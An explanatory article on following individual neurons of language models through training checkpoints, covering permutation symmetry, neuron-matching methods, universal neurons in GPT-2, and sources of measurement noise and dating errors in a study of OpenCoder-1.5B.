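# Following individual neurons through the training of a neural network, and why the results are hard to interpret

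## Neurons, checkpoints and what a trajectory records

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most of this work examines a network after training has ended. A smaller body of research examines copies of the network saved during training to determine when each internal part took on its final function and what it did before. The smallest part that researchers usually follow this way is the neuron.

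Most of the networks in question are language models. A language model takes text, split into word-pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each of many training steps, the training program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch. The program then adjusts the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

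### What one neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position a vector, the residual stream, runs through the whole stack, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, often abbreviated MLP, which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form of the feed-forward part as

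$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one position, $W_1$ holds the input weights, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, $W_2$ holds the output weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets, and $\Delta h$ is what the layer adds back to the stream.

A neuron is one entry of the vector in the middle. For neuron $i$, let $u_i$ be its row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ its column of $W_2$. Its activation is

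$$a_i = \sigma(u_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

and its contribution to the layer's output is $a_i v_i$. So the neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through $\sigma$ (the original transformer used a function that turns negative numbers into zero), and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. Many recent models use a gated variant, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the two sums together after passing one of them through the nonlinearity. The definition of a neuron carries over: it is still one entry of the hidden vector, just before the output weights.

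Individual neurons are a sensible unit to examine for a mathematical reason. One could rotate the axes of the residual stream and adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and the network would compute essentially the same thing, so no single axis of the stream is special. The hidden vector of a feed-forward layer does not allow this, because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. Researchers call its axes a privileged basis. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) points out that the things a network represents can line up with its neurons but don't have to.

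### Checkpoints, index and role

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights at one point in training. A researcher can load it to run any text through the network as it was at that point, read every activation, and alter any part. The checkpoints of one training run normally share one architecture, and ordinary training changes the numbers in the weight matrices without reordering the rows. Each neuron therefore keeps the same index throughout, for instance layer 12, position 3,007.

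A neuron's role is what it responds to and how it affects the output, and nothing in the training procedure keeps that role fixed.

### Three records of one neuron

A trajectory is the sequence of measurements of one neuron over successive checkpoints, and there are three useful things to measure.

The most direct record of a neuron's training is its input and output weight vectors at each checkpoint. Collecting this record requires no text and leaves the researcher few choices. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for programming code with a residual stream 2,240 numbers wide. The model uses SwiGLU, so each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector, or 6,720 weights in total. The distance between a neuron's weights at two checkpoints shows how far it has moved, but not what it responds to. That distance can even mislead about whether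 the response has changed, because the input $h$ comes from earlier layers that are also training. A neuron could come to respond to different text even if its own weights stayed the same.

The activation profile deals with that. One fixes a sample of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, runs it through every checkpoint $t$, and records

$$p_i(t) = \big(a_i(x_1; t), \dots, a_i(x_N; t)\big)$$

A correlation near 1 between the activation profiles at two checkpoints means that the neuron's activation still rises and falls on the same inputs. In *Representational drift in a code model*, a study of OpenCoder-1.5B during its main training run, Wilam (2026) used a condensed version of this profile for 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for" or a list comprehension. Each construct had one set of prompts in which it played its grammatical role and another in which the same token appeared elsewhere,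 such as inside a comment or a string. Subtracting the neuron's mean activation on the second set from its mean on the first gives one number per neuron for each construct. Averaging removes the peculiarities of single prompts, and the subtraction removes the response to the token itself. An activation profile covers only the inputs in the sample, so a neuron that responds to German legal prose may look inert when tested only on Python.

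Neither record establishes that the network makes any use of the neuron. For that one has to remove it, a procedure known as ablation: force its activation to zero (or to its average value), run the text again, and take the rise in loss,

$$\Delta_i(t) = L(t \mid a_i = 0) - L(t)$$

This is the only causal measurement of the three, but if two neurons do the same thing, removing either one may do almost no damage, so the measurement can miss both. Removing a whole set of neurons partly solves this problem. Wilam removed the 5% of neurons (7,373) that responded most to a construct and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size.

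The three records don't always change together. A neuron's profile $p_i$ may stay the same while $\Delta_i$ falls to zero because later layers stop using what the neuron adds to the stream.

### Following every neuron

Most studies of training pick a few components that matter in the finished model and trace them back through earlier checkpoints. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, suggest using 8 to 15 checkpoints and advise students not to run every analysis on all of them. Global tracking instead follows every neuron at every checkpoint. It therefore includes neurons that performed a function early in training but later stopped, which a selection based on the final model would miss.

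The price is size. OpenCoder-1.5B has 24 layers, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for code, puts the feed-forward width at 6,144 neurons per layer:

$$24 \times 6{,}144 = 147{,}456 \text{ neurons}$$

Wilam used 35 checkpoints from the main training run, which gives 5,160,960 neuron-checkpoint pairs. The same analysis of the 8-billion-parameter OpenCoder would start from 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

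At 6,720 weights for each pair of neuron and checkpoint, the weight trajectories of OpenCoder-1.5B come to about 35 billion numbers, which fit on an ordinary disk. Activation profiles take fairly little compute, since a single pass of the text through a checkpoint yields the activations of all 147,456 neurons. Ablation takes much more, because removing neurons one at a time requires a separate pass for each. Description is the step that does not scale, since a person who spent one minute looking at each pair would need about 86,000 hours, or 43 working years. A global study therefore has to replace reading with a statistic computed the same way for every neuron, and it can find only what that statistic captures.

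### What researchers want from a trajectory

One use of checkpoints is to date when an ability forms. Aggregate loss usually falls smoothly and hides changes in individual skills. For example, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) found that in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Examining the model's internals at each checkpoint allows finer dating. The best-known case concerns attention heads, the individual units within a model's attention layers. Olsson and colleagues (2022), whose work Barez and colleagues review, found that heads that continue a repeated sequence by looking back at its earlier occurrence formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The model's ability to use long context improved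 sharply over the same period, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

Researchers also want to know what causes an ability to develop. Removing a component from a finished model can show that the model depends on it, but not that the component's formation produced the ability. Olsson and colleagues tested for this causal link by changing the architecture so that the mechanism, which normally takes two layers, could form in one. One-layer models then acquired an ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Researchers can also test causes by restarting training from a saved checkpoint several times, changing one factor each time, such as the order of the data, and comparing the results.

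The third hope concerns safety. If an unwanted mechanism forms inside a model before it affects behaviour, someone monitoring the internals could notice it early. The evidence for such lead time comes largely from small, controlled settings. Networks that learn modular addition can memorise their training examples quickly, fail on new ones for a long time, and then improve abruptly, a pattern known as grokking. A quantity computed from the internals shows the general solution growing throughout the apparent standstill. According to the Bau Lab's notes for students, tracking it could have predicted the jump 2,000 epochs (passes over the training data) ahead. Barez and colleagues are more reserved, with reason, because almost all of the early-warning evidence is retrospective. Researchers typically derive such quantities from the completed mechanism and then compute them on the saved checkpoints,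 so they already know what to look for.

### Models with public checkpoints

Outside researchers can do none of this unless the developer releases intermediate checkpoints, and most developers release only the final model. Pythia, a suite that the research group EleutherAI trained for studies of this kind, has 16 models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each. One checkpoint is the untrained network, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every 1,000th step. All the models were trained on their data in a fixed order, and Biderman and colleagues supply a tool that reproduces each batch, so a researcher can look up exactly what data a model was trained on between two checkpoints.

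The OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI are larger and more recent. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and the intermediate checkpoints from every training stage for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. OpenCoder's developers also released intermediate checkpoints and named interpretability research among their aims. Huang and colleagues list a reproducible pretraining dataset among the OpenCoder releases, but Wilam reports that the training data was not available and used a public collection of 253,398 Python files instead. Checkpoints are also available for Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses alongside Pythia and OLMo.

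Researchers seldom use every available checkpoint. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses about 20 per model, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154. The choice matters because a change can be dated only to the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints. Wilam's 35 checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart up to 84 billion tokens, then spread out until the last gap is 91,000 steps. The first is at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.2% of the way through training. By then the response to 167 of the 169 constructs was already concentrated in a small share of the neurons, so the checkpoints don't show how that concentration formed. Pythia has twelve checkpoints before the same token count.

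### Two difficulties

Three more terms are needed to say what can go wrong.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space, the space with one axis for each neuron. This would explain polysemantic neurons, though Barez and colleagues note that these can also arise in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

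A feature is a direction in activation space that is learned by a sparse dictionary and meant to represent one concept. A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary model that reconstructs activations from a few active components at a time. Other authors use "feature" more broadly, for any basic unit of a network's representations.

The first difficulty is that a neuron's role changes while its index stays the same. In Wilam's record, the set of neurons that responded most to each of the 169 constructs was still changing at the last checkpoint. A curve labelled "layer 12, position 3,007" may therefore describe one role for a while and then another, and the label doesn't show when the change happened.

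The second difficulty is that a neuron may have several roles at once, although researchers have disputed since October 2026 how common this is. Each difficulty makes the other harder to diagnose. Suppose a neuron responds to closing brackets at one checkpoint, and to closing brackets and French at the next. It may have gained a role in between, or it may have had both all along, and the earlier profile did not show the French response because it was too faint or because French was too rare in the sample.

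## Deciding that a neuron is the same one at a later checkpoint

People who call neuron identity unstable may mean that neuron 3,007 in a layer of one model has nothing to do with neuron 3,007 in the same layer of a separately trained copy. This follows from algebra and holds for every network with ordinary feed-forward layers. Or they may mean that neuron 3,007 of a single model does something different late in training from what it did early on. This is an empirical claim, and it can be true of some neurons and not others.

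### Why the numbering means nothing between models

Take a layer of two neurons that reads a single number $h$ and uses the nonlinearity $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. Neuron 1 computes $\sigma(2h)$ and has output weight 3. Neuron 2 computes $\sigma(1-h)$ and has output weight 5. At $h = 0.5$ the layer's output is

$$3\,\sigma(2h) + 5\,\sigma(1-h) = 3 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

If we swap the two neurons, moving each one's input weight, offset and output weight together, the sum has the same two terms in the opposite order. The output is still 5.5, and the swap leaves the output unchanged for every other $h$ too. The output weights have to move because swapping only the input weights and offsets would give $3 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 1 = 6.5$.

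A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ such orderings, all of which compute the same function. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) writes the general case with a permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the entries of a vector. Because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$, and because $P^\top P$ is the identity,

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) = (W_2 P^\top)\,\sigma(P W_1 h + P b_1)$$

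The 6,144 neurons in one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B can be reordered, along with their weights, in $n!$ ways without changing the network's output, and here $n!$ has more than 20,000 digits. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) credits this permutation symmetry to Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and notes that a transformer's attention heads have a similar one.

Training doesn't put neurons in a standard order either. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that the usual ways of drawing the random starting weights have the same symmetry as the architecture. A role that ends up at position 12 with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training) could equally well end up at position 4,000 with another, so comparing networks from two seeds index by index pairs their neurons arbitrarily.

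This problem does not arise within one run, because training never reorders the neurons. A role can still move from one neuron to another, since the symmetry makes the loss equally low whichever neuron performs it. If two neurons gradually exchanged weights during training, the final network would compute exactly what it would have computed without the exchange. A researcher tracking neurons by index would correctly report that the two had changed roles.

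### Why a single neuron is a meaningful axis

Reordering the neurons of a layer leaves its function intact, but mixing them does not, because the neurons form a privileged basis. Suppose two neurons receive the weighted sums $(1, -1)$, which the nonlinearity turns into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and undoing the rotation then gives $(1, -1)$ rather than $(1, 0)$. This is true even before training.

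The residual stream has no privileged basis by construction, but in practice its coordinates stand out somewhat. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update for each coordinate separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, explain how this rescaling could have that effect. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and the rotation is undone afterward, plain gradient descent produces the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

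Residual coordinates match across models only slightly better than randomly rotated ones do. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired residual coordinates of Pythia-160M with their closest counterparts in other models and found an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. Between Pythia models with different seeds, this gap averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end, and most of the growth came after about step 30,000. A residual coordinate therefore becomes distinct from an arbitrary direction only slowly during training.

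Even among feed-forward neurons, as de Varda and colleagues stress, a privileged axis need not be monosemantic.

### Ways of matching neurons

The simplest method is to match neurons by index and correlate neuron $i$'s activation profiles at the two checkpoints. A low correlation means that the neuron's response has changed, but doesn't show whether another neuron has taken over its old role.

To find out, one has to search. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in one network and $a'_j$ that of neuron $j$ in another, which may be a later checkpoint or a different seed. The Pearson correlation over a shared set of inputs is

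$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - \mu_i)(a'_j - \mu'_j)\big]}{s_i\, s'_j}$$

where $\mu$ is a neuron's mean activation and $s$ its standard deviation. The match for neuron $i$ is the $j$ with the highest $\rho_{ij}$. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it ignores scale, so that a neuron whose activations all double still correlates perfectly with its former self. Correlation can miss relationships that are not linear, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, which captures any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

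A search for the highest correlation always returns some neuron, however poor the match. The best of tens of thousands of candidates may also correlate well by chance. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) addresses this by choosing the pairs on one set of inputs and scoring them on another. Using more inputs does not help when many neurons in a layer respond partly to the same thing, such as a token's position in the text. Even a random mixture of those neurons will then correlate with a neuron elsewhere that responds to position.

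Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore subtract what random mixtures achieve. They call the difference the excess correlation:

$$e_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{ik} - r_{ik}^{\text{mix}}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of other models, and $r_{ik}$ is neuron $i$'s highest correlation with any neuron of model $k$. The baseline $r_{ik}^{\text{mix}}$ is its highest correlation with any mixture of model $k$'s neurons. These mixtures come from multiplying each layer's activations by a random Gaussian matrix, which is roughly a rotation. A neuron whose best correlations average 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with mixtures has an excess of 0.6. If the other models represent the same information along directions unrelated to their neurons, the best correlations with real neurons and with mixtures are about equal, and the excess is near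 zero.

Both searches are greedy, in that each neuron takes its best partner without regard to the others. Several neurons can end up with the same partner while some candidates get none. One-to-one assignment forbids this. It looks for the pairing in which every neuron has its own partner and the sum of the correlations is as high as possible. The two approaches can disagree considerably, as this made-up table shows for three neurons in each of two networks:

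| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Greedy matching takes the highest value in each row. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 also with B1, and A3 with B2, for a total of 2.50, and leaves B3 out. There are $3! = 6$ one-to-one pairings, with totals of 0.60, 1.20, 1.55, 1.70, 1.85 and 2.00. The highest total comes from pairing A1 with B2 (0.80), A2 with B1 (0.85) and A3 with B3 (0.35). Only A2 keeps its greedy partner. Because A2 has no good alternative to B1, A1 is matched with B2 instead. This leaves A3 with B3, and its correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.35 although A3 itself has not changed.

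The Hungarian algorithm, the standard method for this problem, finds the best one-to-one pairing without listing every possibility, which would be infeasible with thousands of neurons. But a good one-to-one pairing may not exist. Li and colleagues trained four image-recognition networks from different random seeds and compared one-to-one matching with matching each unit to its closest counterpart, even if another unit had the same one. The two methods agreed for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this may happen when, for example, one network uses six units for a group of related patterns, such as faces, and another uses five. Five of the six can then be matched well, but the sixth has to be paired with an almost unrelated unit.

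The same thing can happen between checkpoints. If two neurons converge on one role during training, greedy matching from the later checkpoint back to the earlier one may match both to the same earlier neuron, whereas one-to-one assignment has to match one of them to a different neuron, even if the correlation is low. This seems to me a reason to treat forced matches with low correlations as no match when tracking neurons.

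Some studies match neurons by their weights instead of their activations. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector and applies Hungarian matching to those vectors. According to *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which aligns separately trained networks to merge them, matching by weights works about as well as matching by activations, runs orders of magnitude faster and needs no input data. Aligning all the layers of two networks at once is much harder than aligning one, because reordering one layer changes what the next layer's weights refer to. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, so researchers align one layer at a time and repeat until the alignment stops improving.

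Matching neurons is easier between checkpoints of a single transformer. Every feed-forward neuron reads from and writes to the residual stream, whose coordinates keep their index throughout the run, so each layer is a separate assignment problem. Like any method that uses only weights, weight matching can miss changes in a neuron's response that occur while its weights stay the same. Researchers also use one-to-one assignment to match learned features.

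### Neurons that recur across seeds

The largest application of excess correlation is the search for universal neurons, neurons whose activations correlate strongly with those of some neuron in a separately trained copy of the model. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the measure for this search. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of the language model GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different seed, and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four.

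About 1.3% of the neurons in the reference copy (1,253 of 98,304) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. They also compared models with the same architecture and training data, which favours agreement, so one would expect fewer matches between models that differ in more than their random seed.

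The universal neurons differ from the rest in ways that suggest each has a narrow role. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, while the weighted sums of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. Many have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular word or word-piece, others to a comma in the previous position, to medical text, or to a token's place in the passage. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, at least one universal neuron responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.

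Many of these neurons also had near-duplicates in their own model. A neuron with several near-duplicates has several plausible matches, and a small change in the sample can decide which one is chosen. Gurnee and colleagues compared weights and found few exact copies. They suggest that near-duplicates may agree on common inputs but differ on rarer ones, or may compute the same thing with independent errors that average out.

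The other 98% or so of neurons don't necessarily do something peculiar to their own model. Li and colleagues found groups of units that jointly represented the same information in different networks even though the individual units did not correspond. If one model concentrates a function in a single neuron and another spreads it over four, the measure would count that function as absent from the second. In the January 2024 preprint of *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentages as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most network behaviour. They left that sentence out of the conclusion of the journal version in June.

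### From universality to persistence

These results describe finished models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to training. The study recorded activations over 5 million tokens in five GPT-2 Small models trained from different seeds, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the run). It compared one reference model with each of the other four separately, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had averaged the excess over all four. A neuron could therefore count as universal with respect to one model and not another. The average shares of universal neurons were as follows.

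| Checkpoint | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 steps | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 steps | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons rises at every threshold, but most of the rise must have come before the first checkpoint. At threshold 0.5, the share at 100,000 steps was already 83% of the share at 300,000. The data show that universal neurons became slightly more common, but not when most of them appeared.

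Nandan and colleagues then asked how many neurons kept the label. Their persistence measure is the conditional probability

$$P_{\text{persist}} = P(\text{universal at } t_2 \mid \text{universal at } t_1)$$

They report that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoint. The figure was above 90% in layers 10 and 11, near the end of the twelve-layer network, and lowest in the middle layers, roughly 2 to 5. It was somewhat lower over the whole interval from 100,000 to 300,000 steps than over either half.

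They also tested whether the universal neurons matter to the model's output by ablating them. The predicted probabilities shifted substantially and the loss rose. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons had little effect. Those neurons make up about 94% of the total, so the result, taken literally, would mean that GPT-2 Small works almost as well without most of its feed-forward neurons. That is a much bigger claim than that universal neurons are important, and it would need replication with exact figures, since the paper gives the results only as graphs. Removing the universal neurons of the first layer also did far more damage than removing those of any deeper layer, so that layer may account for much of the overall effect.

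### What the 80% figure establishes

The persistence measure tests whether a neuron is still universal, not whether it still responds to the same inputs, so a neuron can count as persistent even if its role has changed. For example, a neuron might respond to commas at 100,000 steps and have a close counterpart in another model. If by 300,000 steps it responds to medical text and has a different close counterpart, the measure still counts it as persistent.

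The measure can also make the opposite error and count an unchanged neuron as lost. If its counterpart in the other model drifts away, the neuron's excess correlation might fall from 0.52 to 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5, even though it still responds to exactly the same inputs. Many neurons are close to the threshold, since 58% of those that pass 0.5 at 300,000 steps in the table fail 0.6. The measure therefore depends partly on changes in the second network, and some of the missing 20% may be neurons that barely changed.

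How much the first error matters depends on what happens to a neuron that does change its role. Suppose such a neuron were no more likely than any other to be universal afterwards. Its chance would then be about 5.7%, and persistence of 80% would mean that at most about 21% of universal neurons had changed role, since

$$(1 - q) + 0.057\,q = 0.80 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.21$$

The result is good evidence of stability if that assumption holds, but the assumption is doubtful. Universal neurons tend to have large weights and strongly negative offsets, which make them respond rarely and selectively. A neuron that keeps those properties while its preferred input changes could well move from one common role to another, so the true share of changed roles could be higher than 21%.

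A direct test would correlate each neuron's activations at 100,000 steps with its activations at 300,000 steps, over the same 5 million tokens. This would not require a second model. It would also be useful to check whether the neuron's best partner in the other model has the same index at both checkpoints, though near-duplicate neurons would make the result less clear. Nandan and colleagues collected the activations needed for both tests but report neither test.

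A direct test could also include the neurons that the persistence measure leaves out. At threshold 0.5 the measure covers about one neuron in twenty, and these neurons are not typical, because a neuron qualifies only if a model trained from a different starting point has a similar one. We might expect such neurons to be unusually stable. The 80% figure is therefore compatible with Wilam's finding that the neurons responding most to a Python construct in OpenCoder kept changing up to the last checkpoint. Wilam selected neurons by their response to the construct, whether or not another model had similar ones.

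## Separating real change from measurement noise

A checkpoint's weights are fixed, so running the same text through it twice gives the same activations, apart from rounding. Two researchers can still describe the same neuron at the same checkpoint differently if they use different text, a different cut-off for a strong response or a different scale. Before attributing a difference between checkpoints to training, a researcher has to know how much of a difference these choices alone can produce.

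### Text, threshold and scale

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a unit in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, that seemed to have three different roles. The sentences that activated it most among 164,246 Quora questions seemed to be about the meaning of song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third role.

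Circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task, also depend on the text. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the circuit for a task changes when the prompts are reworded or replaced with a new batch of the same kind. They attribute the effect of rewording to the model's tendency to use different circuits for differently phrased prompts. If so, adding more prompts with the same phrasing would not remove this effect. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are.

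The threshold matters because many studies reduce a graded response to a list, such as the top 5% of neurons. The last neuron on the list and the first one off it barely differ, so a slightly different sample can swap them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which ranks tokens by a unit's response to them, calls the choice of the last token on such a list "close to a coin flip". The cut-off can also change how strong a pattern looks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), the lists of important neurons for two tasks overlapped 5.4 times as much when the tasks came from the same domain as when they came from different domains, with each list holding the top 0.05%. With the top 5%, the ratio was only 1.4. Part of this drop occurs because larger sets drawn from the same pool overlap more by chance.

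The scale used to measure change determines which neurons are listed. A change of 0.5 is large for a neuron that normally varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens, so ranking neurons by the raw change in their activation favours those with a wide range.

### The calibrated concept profile

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, a companion paper to his study of OpenCoder-1.5B, Wilam (2026) tries to fix all three choices in advance and measure their effects. A program generates the two groups of prompts for each Python construct. Set A has the construct in its grammatical role, and set B has the same token elsewhere. For the "for" loop, a set A prompt might contain the line "for iterator in range(3):" followed by a loop body, while some set B prompts use "for" in a list comprehension. A third set, C, is ordinary Python with no particular target construct. The program draws variable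 names, nesting and surrounding statements at the rates found in a public collection of Python files.

Wilam records each neuron's activation $x$ at the construct's first token. To put neurons on a common scale, he measures the neuron's mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ on set C and computes

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

A neuron's ordinary behaviour depends on where one measures it, so each neuron has a separate $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ for each of 20 kinds of position. These combine four classes of token, such as keywords and identifiers, with the five successive fifths of a prompt. The neuron's entry in the construct's profile is then its average $z$ on set A minus its average $z$ on set B:

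$$c_i = \bar z_i^{\,A} - \bar z_i^{\,B}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation on ordinary code averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and it averages 1.1 on set A and 0.7 on set B. The standardised averages are 3 and 1, so the entry is 2. This means the neuron's average activation is two standard deviations higher on the loop than on the word "for" alone.

The construct's carrier set is the 5% of neurons with the largest entries (7,373 neurons). Turnover is the share of these neurons that are no longer in the set at a later checkpoint.

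Subtracting one average from another gives a nonzero result for almost any two groups of prompts, even groups formed at random. Wilam therefore shuffled the A and B labels for 31 constructs and recomputed the profiles. The real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled profiles, and 7.2 times as large in the worst case, so random differences between groups of prompts do not explain the real profiles.

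The neurons in a carrier set depend on the scale and the mix of prompts. When Wilam used fewer than 20 kinds of position, the new carrier sets overlapped the original ones by a median of 0.73 to 0.87, depending on the version. Turnover is less sensitive. In the OpenCoder study, Wilam reports that ignoring a token's place in the prompt changed turnover by only 0.003 to 0.005. He also tried six cut-offs, which gave sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons, and found nearly the same rate of change once he allowed for how much each set could change. A study of this kind can therefore measure fairly reliably how fast a carrier set changes, even if the method affects which neurons are in it.

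### Drawing the prompts twice

To measure the noise, Wilam generates sets A and B twice for every construct. Both draws use the same eight basic code shapes, with 90 prompts for each shape, but the names and surroundings differ. At a trained checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two draws overlap by 0.84, so 16% of the neurons differ even though the network is the same. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 0.05. In an untrained network the overlap is 0.28, so the prompts and the architecture can produce that much agreement without any learning.

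Suppose the turnover between two checkpoints is 0.30, meaning that 2,212 of the 7,373 neurons have left the set. Redrawing the prompts at a single checkpoint would replace 16% of the set, or about 1,180 neurons, so the change beyond noise is

$$0.30 - 0.16 = 0.14$$

or about 1,032 neurons. The subtraction does not identify which of the 2,212 departures belong to those 1,032. For individual neurons, Wilam checks whether a departing neuron's entry fell by more than the difference between its entries in the two draws. It did in 92.5% of departures between neighbouring checkpoints. This test is lenient, because two draws sometimes agree closely by chance and then almost any fall passes.

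The figure of 0.16 may be too low, because both draws use the same eight code shapes and so don't measure how much the choice of shapes matters. When Wilam repeatedly resampled the eight shapes, with repeats allowed, the average overlap between the draws fell to 0.74. Using the resulting 0.26 as the noise in the example would leave a change of only 0.04. That correction is probably too severe, since each resample includes only about five different shapes on average. The 0.16 could also be too high, because Wilam shows every checkpoint the same prompts, and some of a draw's random effects may influence both checkpoints equally and cancel out. The late changes he reports are large enough to remain in either case, at about 0.30 over 20,000 to 30,000 steps after subtracting the noise.

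The same comparison works for whole profiles, without a threshold. Between the first two checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, the median ratio of a construct's profile movement to the distance between the two draws was 8.56. By 84 billion tokens, the ratio for 1,000 steps was 3.56. Checkpoint spacing therefore does more than prompt noise to limit how precisely Wilam can date a change.

### Four errors in dating when neurons settle

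Wilam expected most carrier sets to stop changing at some point during training. Under the rule he chose before reading the OpenCoder data, a set has settled once it keeps at least 70% of its neurons until a later comparison checkpoint and continues to do so to the end of the record. He later found four errors, two in the rule and two in how he measured size and speed.

The most instructive error came from letting the gap between checkpoints vary. A comparison checkpoint could have anywhere from 1.25 to 2 times as many training tokens as the checkpoint under study, and a carrier set keeps fewer of its neurons over a longer gap. Across 1,404 comparisons, the rank correlation between the share kept and the length of the gap was -0.813. Near the end of training, only close comparison checkpoints were left, so the share kept rose and twelve constructs appeared to settle at the same checkpoint,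 at 1.527 trillion tokens. One construct kept 61.1% of its set when the later checkpoint had 1.56 times the tokens and 71.7% when it had 1.25 times, so under the rule it had settled only in the second comparison. Any persistence figure, including the one for universal neurons in GPT-2 Small, should be reported with the gap it was measured over.

The second error arose on a short branch of training, from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens, in which OpenCoder's developers gradually lowered the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). The branch's checkpoints are so close together that nearly every carrier set kept more than 70% of its neurons from the start. All 169 constructs appeared to settle at the branch's first checkpoint, although the record contained no transition from changing to settled.

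Wilam also measured the size of a construct's response on the wrong scale. His plan specified raw activations, but his code used standardised ones, which are divided by the ordinary spread $\sigma_0$. Because $\sigma_0$ shrinks during training, a shrinking response can appear to grow. The standardised size rose for 144 of the 169 constructs, while the raw size fell for 148. Wilam reports that the "for" loop's raw size fell from 184.5 at the first checkpoint to 96.0 at the end, while its standardised size rose from 239.6 to 251.5.

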